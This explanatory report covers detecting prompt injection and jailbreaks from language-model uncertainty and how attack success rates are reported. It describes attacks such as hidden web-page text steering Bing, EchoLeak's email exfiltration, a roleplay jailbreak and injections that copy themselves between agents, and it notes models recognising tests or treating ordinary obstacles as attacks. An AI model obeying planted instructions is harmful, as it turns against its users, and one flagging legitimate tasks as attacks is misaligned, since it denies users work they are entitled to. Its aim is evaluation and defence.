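# Detecting prompt injection and jailbreaks from language-model uncertainty: reported success rates and what they mean

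## Prompt injection, jailbreaks and the measures used to judge a detector

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots, search assistants and software agents that read email run on such models, and people attack them through their input. In a prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in text that the model has to process, and the instruction diverts the model from the user's task. In a jailbreak, someone words a prompt so that a safety-trained model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. Some researchers try to detect both attacks from signs of uncertainty in the model's output, such as widely spread probabilities for the next word or sampled answers that disagree with one another.

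### Who attacks whom

The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, gives a harmless example of the direct kind. A translation app sends the model a fixed instruction to translate the user's text into French. Willison entered text asking the model to use the language of an eighteenth-century pirate instead, and it replied in pirate English. The user is the attacker in this case, and the app's developer is the one harmed, if anyone is. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines direct prompt injection similarly, as the main user supplying instructions that are combined with, and compete with, more trusted ones from the application's designer.

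An indirect prompt injection is placed in a document, web page, email or tool result. In Willison's example, the academic Mark Riedl added white text on a white background to a profile page, asking Microsoft's Bing to mention that he was a time travel expert. Bing then described him that way to people who asked, although he had never accessed the system they were using. NIST notes that a third party carries out this kind of attack and that it often harms the primary user.

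As an example of a jailbreak, suppose a cinema chain trains its chatbot never to reveal the ending of a film. The chatbot refuses when a customer asks for the ending outright, but gives it when the customer then asks it to play a careless critic who spoils every plot. The user is again the attacker, but the target is a restriction on what the model may say, and the attack doesn't require outside text.

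Writers don't always follow these definitions. Willison (2024) complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. *LocalAlign* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, uses the term only for indirect injection and notes that its goals are far more diverse than those of jailbreaks, since an attacker can plant any command. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's message imitates a more authoritative source. So a detection rate for "prompt injection" in one paper may cover attacks that another paper leaves out.

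### One sequence with no hard boundary

Injection works because the developer's instructions and untrusted text reach the model together. Willison's app joined the developer's instruction to the user's text and sent the result to the model. Newer systems add tags that mark which text comes from the developer, the user or a tool, but the tags are part of the same stream of tokens, the words and word pieces that a model processes. An agent may take in web pages, emails and tool outputs that deserve different amounts of trust. Gupta and Tembey (2026) observe in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that all of it enters one token sequence, which passes through the same layers.

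Databases had a similar weakness, which engineers have largely fixed. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into an input such as a web form, and the database runs it. The fix is to send the command and the data separately, so the database can never execute the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no such fix is available for language models. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, the CV may contain hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The model only predicts the next token, and nothing inside it separates the system's request from the hidden text.

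Tags are of limited help. Ye and colleagues found that models internally represent the source of a passage largely by how the passage sounds, even when its tag indicates a different one.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the missing boundary into a theorem. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the word "you" gets the same numbers in a developer's instruction as in a stranger's email. Now imagine an ideal judge who receives one such representation and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely. The judge's lowest possible error rate is

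error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when the two distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the judge errs 1% of the time. It can avoid errors entirely only if there is no overlap, which is impossible for embeddings because trusted and untrusted text share a vocabulary. Delimiters do not restore the boundary between the two kinds of text, because they are also tokens and an attacker can forge them.

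The theorem has limits. Detectors often read the deeper layers, where a token's representation has absorbed its context, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap in those layers instead of deriving it. The theorem rules out perfect prevention inside the shared pipeline, but an error rate above zero can still be very small. It also does not apply where a mechanism outside the model decides which tools may run. It does support David C's advice to developers, which is to treat detection as a way to reduce risk and to distrust any product that claims to stop injection outright.

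### Perplexity and two kinds of entropy

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", it could give "Paris" 0.9 and split the other 0.1 among many thousands of tokens. Software then picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. An uncertainty signal is a number computed from these probabilities, or from how much several sampled answers differ, to estimate the model's uncertainty.

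Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text. For a text of N tokens, where the model gave the tokens that actually occurred the probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N )

with natural logarithms, as in every formula here. Take three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The formula gives 4, which means that the model did as well on average as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. Replace the last token with one of probability 0.001 and the perplexity rises to 20.

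Perplexity is an average over all the tokens in a text, so a short run of unlikely tokens raises it less when the text is long. If a thousand ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 10 are followed by twenty tokens of near-gibberish with a probability of 0.0001 each, the perplexity of the whole text is only about 11.5. This matters little for a short chat message but a good deal for an instruction buried in a long web page.

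Predictive entropy measures the spread of the probabilities over the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

If four tokens have a probability of 0.25 each, the entropy is 1.39. If one token has 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, it is 0.17. Unlike perplexity, entropy does not depend on which token comes next. A model can put nearly all its probability on one token, giving low entropy, but perplexity rises if a different token follows. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) compute this next-token entropy at each position in a prompt. Other papers use the same name for the entropy over whole answers, so it is worth checking which one a result refers to.

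Whole answers bring a problem of their own, because there are many ways to phrase the same thing. A model that wavers between "Paris" and "It's Paris" has made up its mind about the capital of France. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore proposed semantic entropy, which ignores differences in wording. One samples several answers to the same question, groups those that share a meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups:

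SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the meanings c

Here p(c) is the total probability of all the answers with meaning c. In the paper's worked example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these are treated as three separate answers. Grouping the two Paris answers into one meaning with probability 0.9 gives a semantic entropy of 0.33.

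Many commercial models do not reveal their probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, offer a discrete version for such cases, in which p(c) is just the share of sampled answers that carry meaning c. With five samples it works out like this:

| How five sampled answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy |
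|---|---|
| All five share one meaning | 0 |
| Four and one | 0.50 |
| Three and two | 0.67 |
| Five different meanings | 1.61 |

Semantic entropy is a coarse score when computed from five answers, because it can take only seven values. It can also miss rare behaviour. A model that complies with a harmful request one time in twenty will give five refusals about 77% of the time, and its semantic entropy will then be 0.

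The grouping step also introduces errors. Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as equivalent when each logically implies the other, and they use a smaller language model to judge this. Against 300 hand-labelled cases, the smaller model was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. In one failure that Farquhar and colleagues describe, the grouping step separated answers with a full date from an answer with only the year, so the method counted the answering model as uncertain even though its answers did not conflict.

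Kuhn and colleagues developed semantic entropy to judge when to trust a model's answers to questions, and Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect a kind of hallucination they call confabulation. Confabulations are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so sampling again may well give a different one. Semantic entropy suits them because arbitrary answers vary in meaning from sample to sample. Neither group designed the measure to detect attacks. Farquhar and colleagues also state that their method does not address models that are confidently wrong because training has systematically produced dangerous or misleading behaviour, a limit that is directly relevant to attacks.

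### Why an attack might leave a model unsure

The case for uncertainty-based detection starts from two explanations of why jailbreaks succeed, which NIST also uses to classify manual techniques. One is "competing objectives", where a prompt sets the model's trained tendency to follow instructions against its safety training. If both are strong, the probabilities at the start of the answer should split between refusing and complying, and sampled answers should include some of each. That would raise predictive entropy and semantic entropy.

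The other explanation is "mismatched generalization", in which the prompt falls outside the kinds of text that safety training covered but the model can still understand it. Examples are requests in an unusual encoding or a less common language. Because such prompts are odd text, they should have high perplexity.

Nikolenko and colleagues expect jailbreak prompts to change how entropy rises and falls from one token to the next, even if the average entropy over the prompt is about the same as for a harmless one.

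This is plausible, but there are reasons for doubt even before looking at any data. A jailbreak that works well may settle the conflict instead of provoking it, so that the model complies every time. Consistent compliance has the same low semantic entropy as consistent refusal. Plenty of harmless text is also odd, such as computer code and text in rare languages. And an attack doesn't have to read strangely, because attackers can restrict their search to prompts with low perplexity, as NIST notes.

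The hypothesis also fits jailbreaks better than indirect injection. Riedl's hidden note was plain English and broke no safety rule, so there was no refusal for it to compete with. Any uncertainty in Bing would have to come from a conflict between the note and the user's question, and there may be no such conflict for a search engine designed to take facts from web pages.

Many systems use a guard model, a separate classifier that scores inputs or outputs as attack or harmless. Researchers sometimes study the guard's confidence in its own verdict, which often has a similar name to the uncertainty of the target model, the one under attack, but doesn't measure it. If a guard gives an email a 0.98 probability of being an attack, the entropy over its two possible verdicts is 0.10, which is close to certainty. At a probability of 0.5, the entropy reaches its maximum of 0.69. The target model's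 entropy can be very high for an innocent reason, such as a request for a poem, where hundreds of words would do equally well as the next one. The two models may still fail on the same attacks, and NIST warns that the failures of such detection systems can correlate with those of the models they monitor.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Whatever signal a detector uses, it produces a score for each input and flags the inputs that score above some threshold. Take an invented test with 100 attacks and 100 harmless inputs:

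| Detector's score | Attacks | Harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 5 |
| Middle | 25 | 15 |
| Low | 15 | 80 |

With the threshold just below the high band, the detector flags 65 inputs, of which 60 are attacks and 5 are harmless. The detection rate, also known as recall or the true positive rate, is the share of attacks flagged, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs flagged, here 5 out of 100, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, here 60 out of 65, or 92%.

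Lowering the threshold to include the middle band raises the detection rate to 85%, but it also raises the false positive rate to 20% and reduces precision to 81%. The detector and its scores are the same, so a detection rate reported without its false positive rate means very little. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are attacks. Half the inputs in this test are attacks, and precision would be lower if attacks were rarer.

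Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the table, there are 10,000 possible pairs of one attack and one harmless input. The attack is in a higher band in 7,700 of them and in the same band in 1,875. Counting ties as half gives 8,637.5 out of 10,000, an AUROC of 0.86.

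Nikolenko and colleagues report AUROC because it is useful for comparing signals, but someone running a chatbot has to pick a threshold. This detector's AUROC of 0.86 looks respectable, yet it misses 40 of every 100 attacks if the operator can tolerate false alarms on no more than 5% of harmless messages.

### Harmful requests, attempted attacks and successful attacks

All these figures depend on what goes into the column headed "Attacks", and papers fill it with different things.

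A harmful request is one that a safety-trained model ought to refuse. A person who plainly asks for help with a crime has made a harmful request without attempting a jailbreak. The cinema customer did attempt a jailbreak, and the pirate prompt was an injection, but neither asked for anything dangerous. A detector that responds only to dangerous subject matter would miss both, and it might also flag a legitimate question from a novelist or a nurse.

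Papers differ on whether a harmful request counts as a jailbreak on its own. Nikolenko and colleagues take their jailbreak prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Ye and colleagues also use StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, but treat the raw requests as a no-attack baseline and count jailbreaks separately. The same request can therefore be a jailbreak in one paper and part of the baseline in the other. Nikolenko and colleagues also include harmless prompts written in a style close to that of harmful ones, which makes it harder for a score to separate the two by topic or tone alone.

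Gupta and Tembey distinguish between the presence of an injection and a successful attack. An injection is present if the input contains a planted instruction, regardless of how the model responds. The attack succeeds only if the response materially follows that instruction. Quoting the instruction, translating it, warning the user about it or refusing it does not count. Success therefore depends on the target model as well as the attack. By this standard, 800 of the 2,000 attacks they ran on one open-weight model succeeded, and 569 of 2,000 on another.

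Whether a detector should flag all attempted attacks or only successful ones depends on its purpose. A security team looking for hostile users will want to know about failed attempts, while someone whose email assistant is about to forward private messages cares whether the attack is working. Uncertainty signals may perform differently on the two tasks, because a model could be quite sure of what to write next whether it has firmly ignored an injection or firmly obeyed it. A detector that runs before the model answers has no response to inspect, so it can only predict whether an attack will succeed.

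## How often attacks succeed against deployed models, and how success is counted

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw that came to light in mid-2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's email and documents. An attacker could send an email containing hidden text, and Copilot would process it in the background and leak confidential data without anyone clicking on anything. EchoLeak's entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, confirms that the flaw existed, but not that criminals ever used it.

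In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, a framework that developers use to connect models to tools. The framework turned a model's output into tool calls in a way that let an injected instruction run unauthorised code. Cross blames the framework, not the model. A more robust model might have made the attack harder, but testing the model alone would not have revealed the flaws.

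OpenAI's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, found that some injections in simulated environments made an agent pursue the attacker's goal and also copy the injection into its email replies, files and Slack posts, where other agents could pick it up. A success rate counts only the first compromised agent, not any others compromised by those copies.

Cases like these can't be used to calculate a success rate because nobody counts the failed attempts. Costs are also hard to estimate. Cross cites an IBM figure of $5.89 million per breach, but the example that follows, a $40 million theft from Step Finance, involved no AI agent. Published success rates therefore come from tests, where the tester chooses the model, the task, the attacks and the definition of success.

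### What the developers report

Developers publish a safety report called a system card with each major model. OpenAI's cards give a robustness score for prompt injection, which is the share of attacks the model resists. The attack success rate is 100% minus this score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a score of 99.79% for indirect injection, up from 96.23% for the previous model, and 99.99% for direct injection.

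Most people who use ChatGPT don't get Astra, though. On October 7 the company gave most paid plans GPT-6 Sol and the free and Go plans GPT-6 Luna, and it published a separate card for them, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported the scores from that card in an article by 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. For the generation before, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) has the rates that OpenAI added to its GPT-5.6 card in August. Put as attack success rates, the figures are:

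| Model | Indirect injection | Direct injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | about 0.05% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20% | 0.21% |

Indirect attacks succeeded about 3.7% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, about 2.9% against GPT-6 Sol and about 0.21% against Astra, so GPT-6 Sol is much closer to the older model than to Astra. The smallest model may have become more vulnerable, since TechRepublic reports a rate of 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 4.20% for its successor. The attacks may also have become harder to resist between August and October.

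The attacks come from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. On a replica of an existing indirect-injection contest, OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. The choice of attacker alone can therefore change the measured success rate more than sixfold.

But OpenAI also used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6, and it continued that approach with Astra. The 99.79% is therefore good evidence that Astra resists the kind of attack it was trained on, but weaker evidence about how it handles attackers who use other methods.

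Attack sets also become less useful as models' scores approach the maximum, and a perfect score on known attacks mostly indicates that the test needs new ones. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still used two older tests that place known attacks in tool output. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scores rose from 0.649 to 1.000 on the easier test, which covered connectors to outside services, and from 0.423 to 0.910 on the harder one, which used stronger attacks on search and function calling. By September, OpenAI had dropped both tests because recent models had saturated them.

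Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes the model as the company's most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Anthropic also tests coding, computer use and browser use separately, which is useful because success rates can differ widely between settings. VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 that all 200 injection attempts failed in a constrained coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

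### An outside test on office tasks

*FrontierBreach* is a benchmark from PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security. PromptArmor used an automated pipeline to plant attacks in tasks from GDPval, an existing set of professional tasks. It based the attacks on attack chains that its researchers had found in real products. In one task, the agent must analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. The attacker's aims include stealing data, installing ransomware and manipulating systems without authorisation. PromptArmor describes its verification as deterministic, meaning that a fixed check decides whether an attack succeeded, rather than another model's judgement. All the models ran at medium reasoning effort.

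Some of the results, with PromptArmor's 95% margins:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% ± 7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

The differences between the top and bottom of the ranking are far too large to be chance, but the differences between neighbouring models could be. The margins of error overlap for Carbon and Argon, for Argon and Astra, and for Astra and Fable 5.2. Newer models are not always safer. Grok improved a great deal between versions 4.5 and 4.7, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3, which had an attack success rate of 31.4%.

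PromptArmor's margins of error may be too narrow. All 22 percentages on its leaderboard match a whole number of successes out of 210, and the results are labeled "k=5", which would fit 42 test cases run five times each. With 210 independent trials, the margin at a rate of 50% would be about 6.8 points, close to the 7.1 that PromptArmor gives. But five runs of the same case are not independent. If all five runs of each case always gave the same result, there would be only 42 independent results, and the margin would be about 15 points.

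On the same reading, Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% represents five successes, which could be five different attacks that each worked once or one attack that worked every time. Google would presumably want to know which, because a single reliable attack is easier to fix but more useful to a criminal until it is fixed.

PromptArmor has a commercial interest in alarming results and advertises FrontierBreach as having the leading attack success rates on frontier models from every provider. This means PromptArmor was looking for attacks that work, though its results may still be correct. OpenAI, by contrast, was testing its models against an attacker the models had been trained on. Neither approach estimates how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

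### Five rates for one model

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in enough tests to show how much the test matters:

| Test | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, connectors | Known attacks in tool output | 0.0% |
| OpenAI, direct injection | GPT-Red's attacks through chat | about 0.05% |
| OpenAI, indirect injection | GPT-Red's attacks through tools and external content | 3.77% |
| OpenAI, search and function calling | Stronger versions of known attacks | 9.0% |
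| FrontierBreach | Attacks planted in office tasks | 33.3% |

The jump from 0% to a third must come mostly from differences between the tests, though OpenAI may also have changed the model slightly between them, as its cards often compare recent snapshots. Astra's results also vary by test, from 0.21% on OpenAI's own indirect test to 7.6% on FrontierBreach, which is 36 times as high.

This is why rates from different tests should not be ranked together. Comparing Astra's 0.21% with the 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 would make OpenAI's models look about 85 times safer than Anthropic's. On FrontierBreach, where Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model than Opus 4.6, faced the same tasks, the rates were 7.6% for Astra and 10.0% for Fable 5.2, a difference that could be chance.

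The tests also define success differently. A direct injection can succeed by making a translation app answer in pirate English or reveal a trade secret. FrontierBreach focuses on consequences such as theft and ransomware. An even stricter test could require that the agent's final message give no hint of the attack, since users often read nothing else. This would lower the success rate, but the remaining successes would be the most dangerous.

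Reported success rates also depend on which defences were active during the test. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect it in production. The result is useful for judging the model's training, but it overstates how easily a customer could jailbreak the product. A company deciding whether to let an agent read its email needs a rate for the whole system, including the permissions it plans to give the agent.

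The choice of attacks can also favour a new model over an old one. For one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, and it warns that those earlier models are bound to look bad on this test. Suppose two models are equally robust and each fails on 5% of all possible prompts, but not the same 5%. If a tester collects only prompts that beat the first model, that model will fail every time and the second will fail 5% of the time, so the second will look much more robust than the first even though it isn't. OpenAI partly guards against a related problem by taking half of the prompts from an attacker whose output it kept out of training.

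Models may also recognise that they are being tested. 鲍 reports OpenAI's warning that its newer models increasingly do this and sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. A model that treats anything odd as an attack would get an excellent robustness score but be frustrating to use, so robustness scores should be reported alongside how often the model still completes the legitimate task.

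A newer model is not necessarily more robust. OpenAI published a separate *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the November release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw regressions in jailbreak resistance, and that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

Changing one variable at a time would make differences between models more meaningful, though the success rates would still be specific to the attacker and tasks used. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes such a method, based on a study of 14 models, in which an adaptive attacker revises the attack while the tester isolates individual variables.

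### Repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 1%, a single attempt fails 99% of the time. All of 100 attempts fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 63%. Here is the same calculation for some of OpenAI's rates:

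| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (Astra, direct) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.21% (Astra, indirect) | 2.1% | 19% | 88% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol, indirect) | 25% | 95% | more than 99.9% |

A score of 97% does not reassure security people because attackers can try repeatedly. At a success rate of 2.87% per attempt, an attacker needs only 24 independent attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Astra's rate raises the number to 330, which is a real improvement, but a program can send 330 emails quickly.

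Real attempts are not independent, however, and the formula greatly overestimates the success of repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. With a 17.8% chance per attempt, it predicts a success rate of 79% after eight attempts, and a chance of about one in 10¹⁷ that 200 attempts would all fail. VentureBeat gives the actual success rate after 200 attempts as 78.6%, about what the formula predicts after eight.

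The likely reason is that the chance of success varies between scenarios. Some fall quickly and others hardly ever. If scenario i has its own chance pᵢ per attempt, the share of scenarios that fall within n attempts is

share = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Three invented cases show the effect. In each, the average chance of success per attempt is 1%, and the attacker gets 100 attempts at each scenario.

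| How the chance is distributed | Share that falls within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every scenario has a 1% chance | 63% |
| One scenario in ten has a 10% chance, the rest none | 10% |
| One scenario in a hundred always falls, the rest never | 1% |

A published average of 1% is compatible with all three. When scenarios vary, the share is always lower than the simple formula predicts, so the formula gives an upper limit for a fixed attack method.

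The limit no longer holds if the attacker learns from earlier attempts. Someone who reads each refusal and rewrites the attack may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests include attackers who probe the model and change strategy in response to its answers. A learning attacker's success rate can exceed the limit when the first attempts are much weaker than the later ones.

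Indirect injection adds another kind of dependence between attempts. If an attacker sends one email to a thousand companies that all use the same assistant, these count as a thousand attempts, but they share a text and a model, so the email may work at nearly all of the companies or nearly none. The formula would predict a small, steady number of victims, but a long period with few victims followed by many at once is more realistic.

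A reported rate should include the number of attempts allowed. OpenAI averages its indirect-injection score over individual queries to the model. Its multi-turn jailbreak test is stricter: the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. A model that behaves the same way in both tests could score 99% by the first method and 37% by the second with 100 attempts.

Repeated attempts can make an attacker easier to detect. OpenAI runs automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single message would reveal. If a jailbreaker needs dozens of attempts from one account, a detector that catches only some of them may still be enough to identify the account. Identifying the account helps less against indirect injection, because it belongs to the victim.

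In the Opus 4.6 test, safeguards reduced the breach rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, preventing a little over a quarter of the breaches. This estimate is uncertain because the test may have used few scenarios. If the rates are shares of scenarios, the smallest number of scenarios that fits both is 14, with 11 breached without safeguards and 8 with them. With 14 scenarios, the 95% interval for the higher rate would run from about 49% to 95%, and the safeguards' whole benefit would be three fewer breached scenarios.

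### Deciding whether an attack worked

A program can often check whether an injection succeeded, for example by looking at whether the agent sent a file to the attacker. A jailbreak usually produces text, and someone has to judge whether it actually provides what the attacker asked for. Since tests produce thousands of answers, researchers generally use another model to judge them.

The choice of judge can make a large difference to the reported success rate. In an invented example, three automated judges score the same answers. Recall here is the share of real successes that a judge finds, and precision is the share of its reported successes that are real. A lenient judge has a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.80. A cautious judge and a very cautious one never report a false success, but their recalls are 0.60 and 0.10.

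These numbers translate directly into errors in the success rate. A judge finds (recall × real successes) correctly, and dividing by precision adds the false ones, so

reported rate = real rate × recall / precision

The lenient judge's recall divided by its precision is 1.2, so if the true attack success rate is 30%, it gives a rate of 36%. The cautious judge gives 18% and the very cautious one 3%. Two papers could therefore report success rates of 3% and 36% for the same answers.

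A judge's precision depends on how often attacks really succeed, so the factor of 1.2 would not hold for a very robust model. In this example, the lenient judge wrongly reports a success for about 10% of failed attacks. If it made errors at that rate on a model where only 1% of attacks succeed, it would report a success rate of about 11%, and about nine in ten of those reported successes would be false.

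In practice the error would probably be smaller, since a robust model mostly gives plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Still, once success rates fall below a few percent, the judge's errors can affect the measured rate as much as the model's behavior does. Humans should then check every reported success, which is feasible because there are few. They should also check a sample of the reported failures, since a judge with low recall would otherwise go unnoticed.

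Scoring a model by its worst result makes judging errors accumulate over repeated attempts, just as successful attacks do. Suppose a model never gives unsafe help, but the judge wrongly reports a success for 0.5% of answers. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report over 200 attempts is 63%, and one is enough to fail the model under a rule that allows no failures. OpenAI makes a similar point about its GPT-5.6 jailbreak test. It expects results to vary more at high attacker budgets, because both the model and the grader have to be robust to every scenario, and it calls the results "directional rather than definitive".

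These errors also affect how well detectors appear to work. Some researchers look for signals that track successful injections rather than attempted ones, and to test such a signal they need to know which attacks succeeded. If the judge has mislabelled the answers, a good signal will look worse than it is, while one that happens to make the same mistakes as the judge will look better than it is.

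### Chance variation and useless answers

Measured success rates would vary between runs even with a perfect judge, because the model samples its words at random and can refuse a prompt on one run and comply with it on the next. A judge that is itself a language model can also give different verdicts on the same answer.

If a test has 100 prompts and each has a 10% chance of success, a run will give ten successes on average, but 95% of runs will give anywhere from about 4 to 16. Two teams could run the same test on the same model and report 6% and 14% without either making a mistake. A team that ran it five times and published only the highest rate would typically report 13% or 14%.

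Running each prompt many times removes the variation between runs, but not the variation that comes from the choice of prompts. If 10 of 100 prompts always succeed and the other 90 never do, every run gives exactly 10%, but a fresh set of 100 prompts from the same source might give 5% or 15%. Near-duplicate attacks, which are common in red-team collections, make the problem worse because they add to the number of prompts without adding much information.

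The reported success rate also depends on how researchers count repeated answers to the same prompt. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of complying and the tester samples five answers per prompt. The average success rate across all answers is 10%, but if the tester counts a prompt as broken when any of its five answers complies, the expected rate is 41%. Both methods are reasonable, but a reader who sees only "attack success rate" can't tell which one the paper used.

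A final difficulty is that a compliant answer may be worthless. Suppose the cinema customer's trick works, but the chatbot makes up the film's ending. A judge checking for compliance records a successful jailbreak, although the customer hasn't learned the real ending. Answers to dangerous requests can also be useless because facts are wrong or steps are missing or out of order.

OpenAI tries to account for this in its multi-turn jailbreak test by scoring whether answers could meaningfully facilitate the harmful request. This is closer to what people worry about than whether the model failed to refuse, but it is harder to apply. The judge has to know whether the instructions would work, and for the most dangerous subjects, few people are qualified to check and trying the instructions would be unsafe. A rate based only on compliance is best read as the share of attacks that got past the model's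 training, and the share that gave an attacker real help may be much lower.

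## What false positives do to a detection rate

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. A detector that catches 95% of the attacks raises 950 correct alerts. If it also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless prompts, it raises 9,990 false alarms, and only about 9% of its alerts are correct. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it raises 999 false alarms, and about 49% of its alerts are correct.

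### From detection rate to precision

The 9% and the 49% are the detector's precision at those two settings. Write D for the detection rate, F for the false positive rate and π for the base rate. Then

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

The term πD is the share of all prompts that are attacks and trigger an alert, and (1 − π)F is the share that are harmless and trigger one anyway. For the million prompts, with D at 95% and π at 0.1%:

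| False positive rate | Correct alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 950 | about 100 | 90% |

A higher detection rate barely improves precision. If the detector caught every attack at a 1% false positive rate, precision would rise from 8.7% to 9.1%.

The same formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

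odds that a flagged prompt is an attack = π / (1 − π) × D / F

The ratio D/F, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly a flag indicates an attack. Here it is 95, which is strong evidence, but the odds of an attack start at 1 to 999, so a flag raises them to only about 1 to 10.5.

The base rate is usually the least certain number in the calculation, because nobody can count the attacks that went unnoticed. With a 1% false positive rate, precision would be 49% if one prompt in 100 were an attack and 0.9% if one in 10,000 were. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which covers the same problem in deepfake defences, therefore recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates.

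### Why balanced test sets hide the false alarms

Researchers often test detectors on roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts. With 1,000 of each, the detector above would produce 950 correct alerts and 10 false alarms, a precision of 99%. Its two error rates are the same as before, and only the mix of inputs has changed.

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that search an agent's record of tool calls for signs of hijacking. In the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous samples, 16% to 86% of the samples were attacks or other anomalies, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the detectors they trained themselves on synthetic agent sessions had an AUROC of 0.879, a detection rate of 77% and a false positive rate of 19%. If 2% of sessions were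 attacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If one session in a thousand were attacked, as in the chatbot example, its precision would be 0.4%. This drop in precision when attacks are rare has been familiar in network security since Axelsson described it for intrusion detection in 2000.

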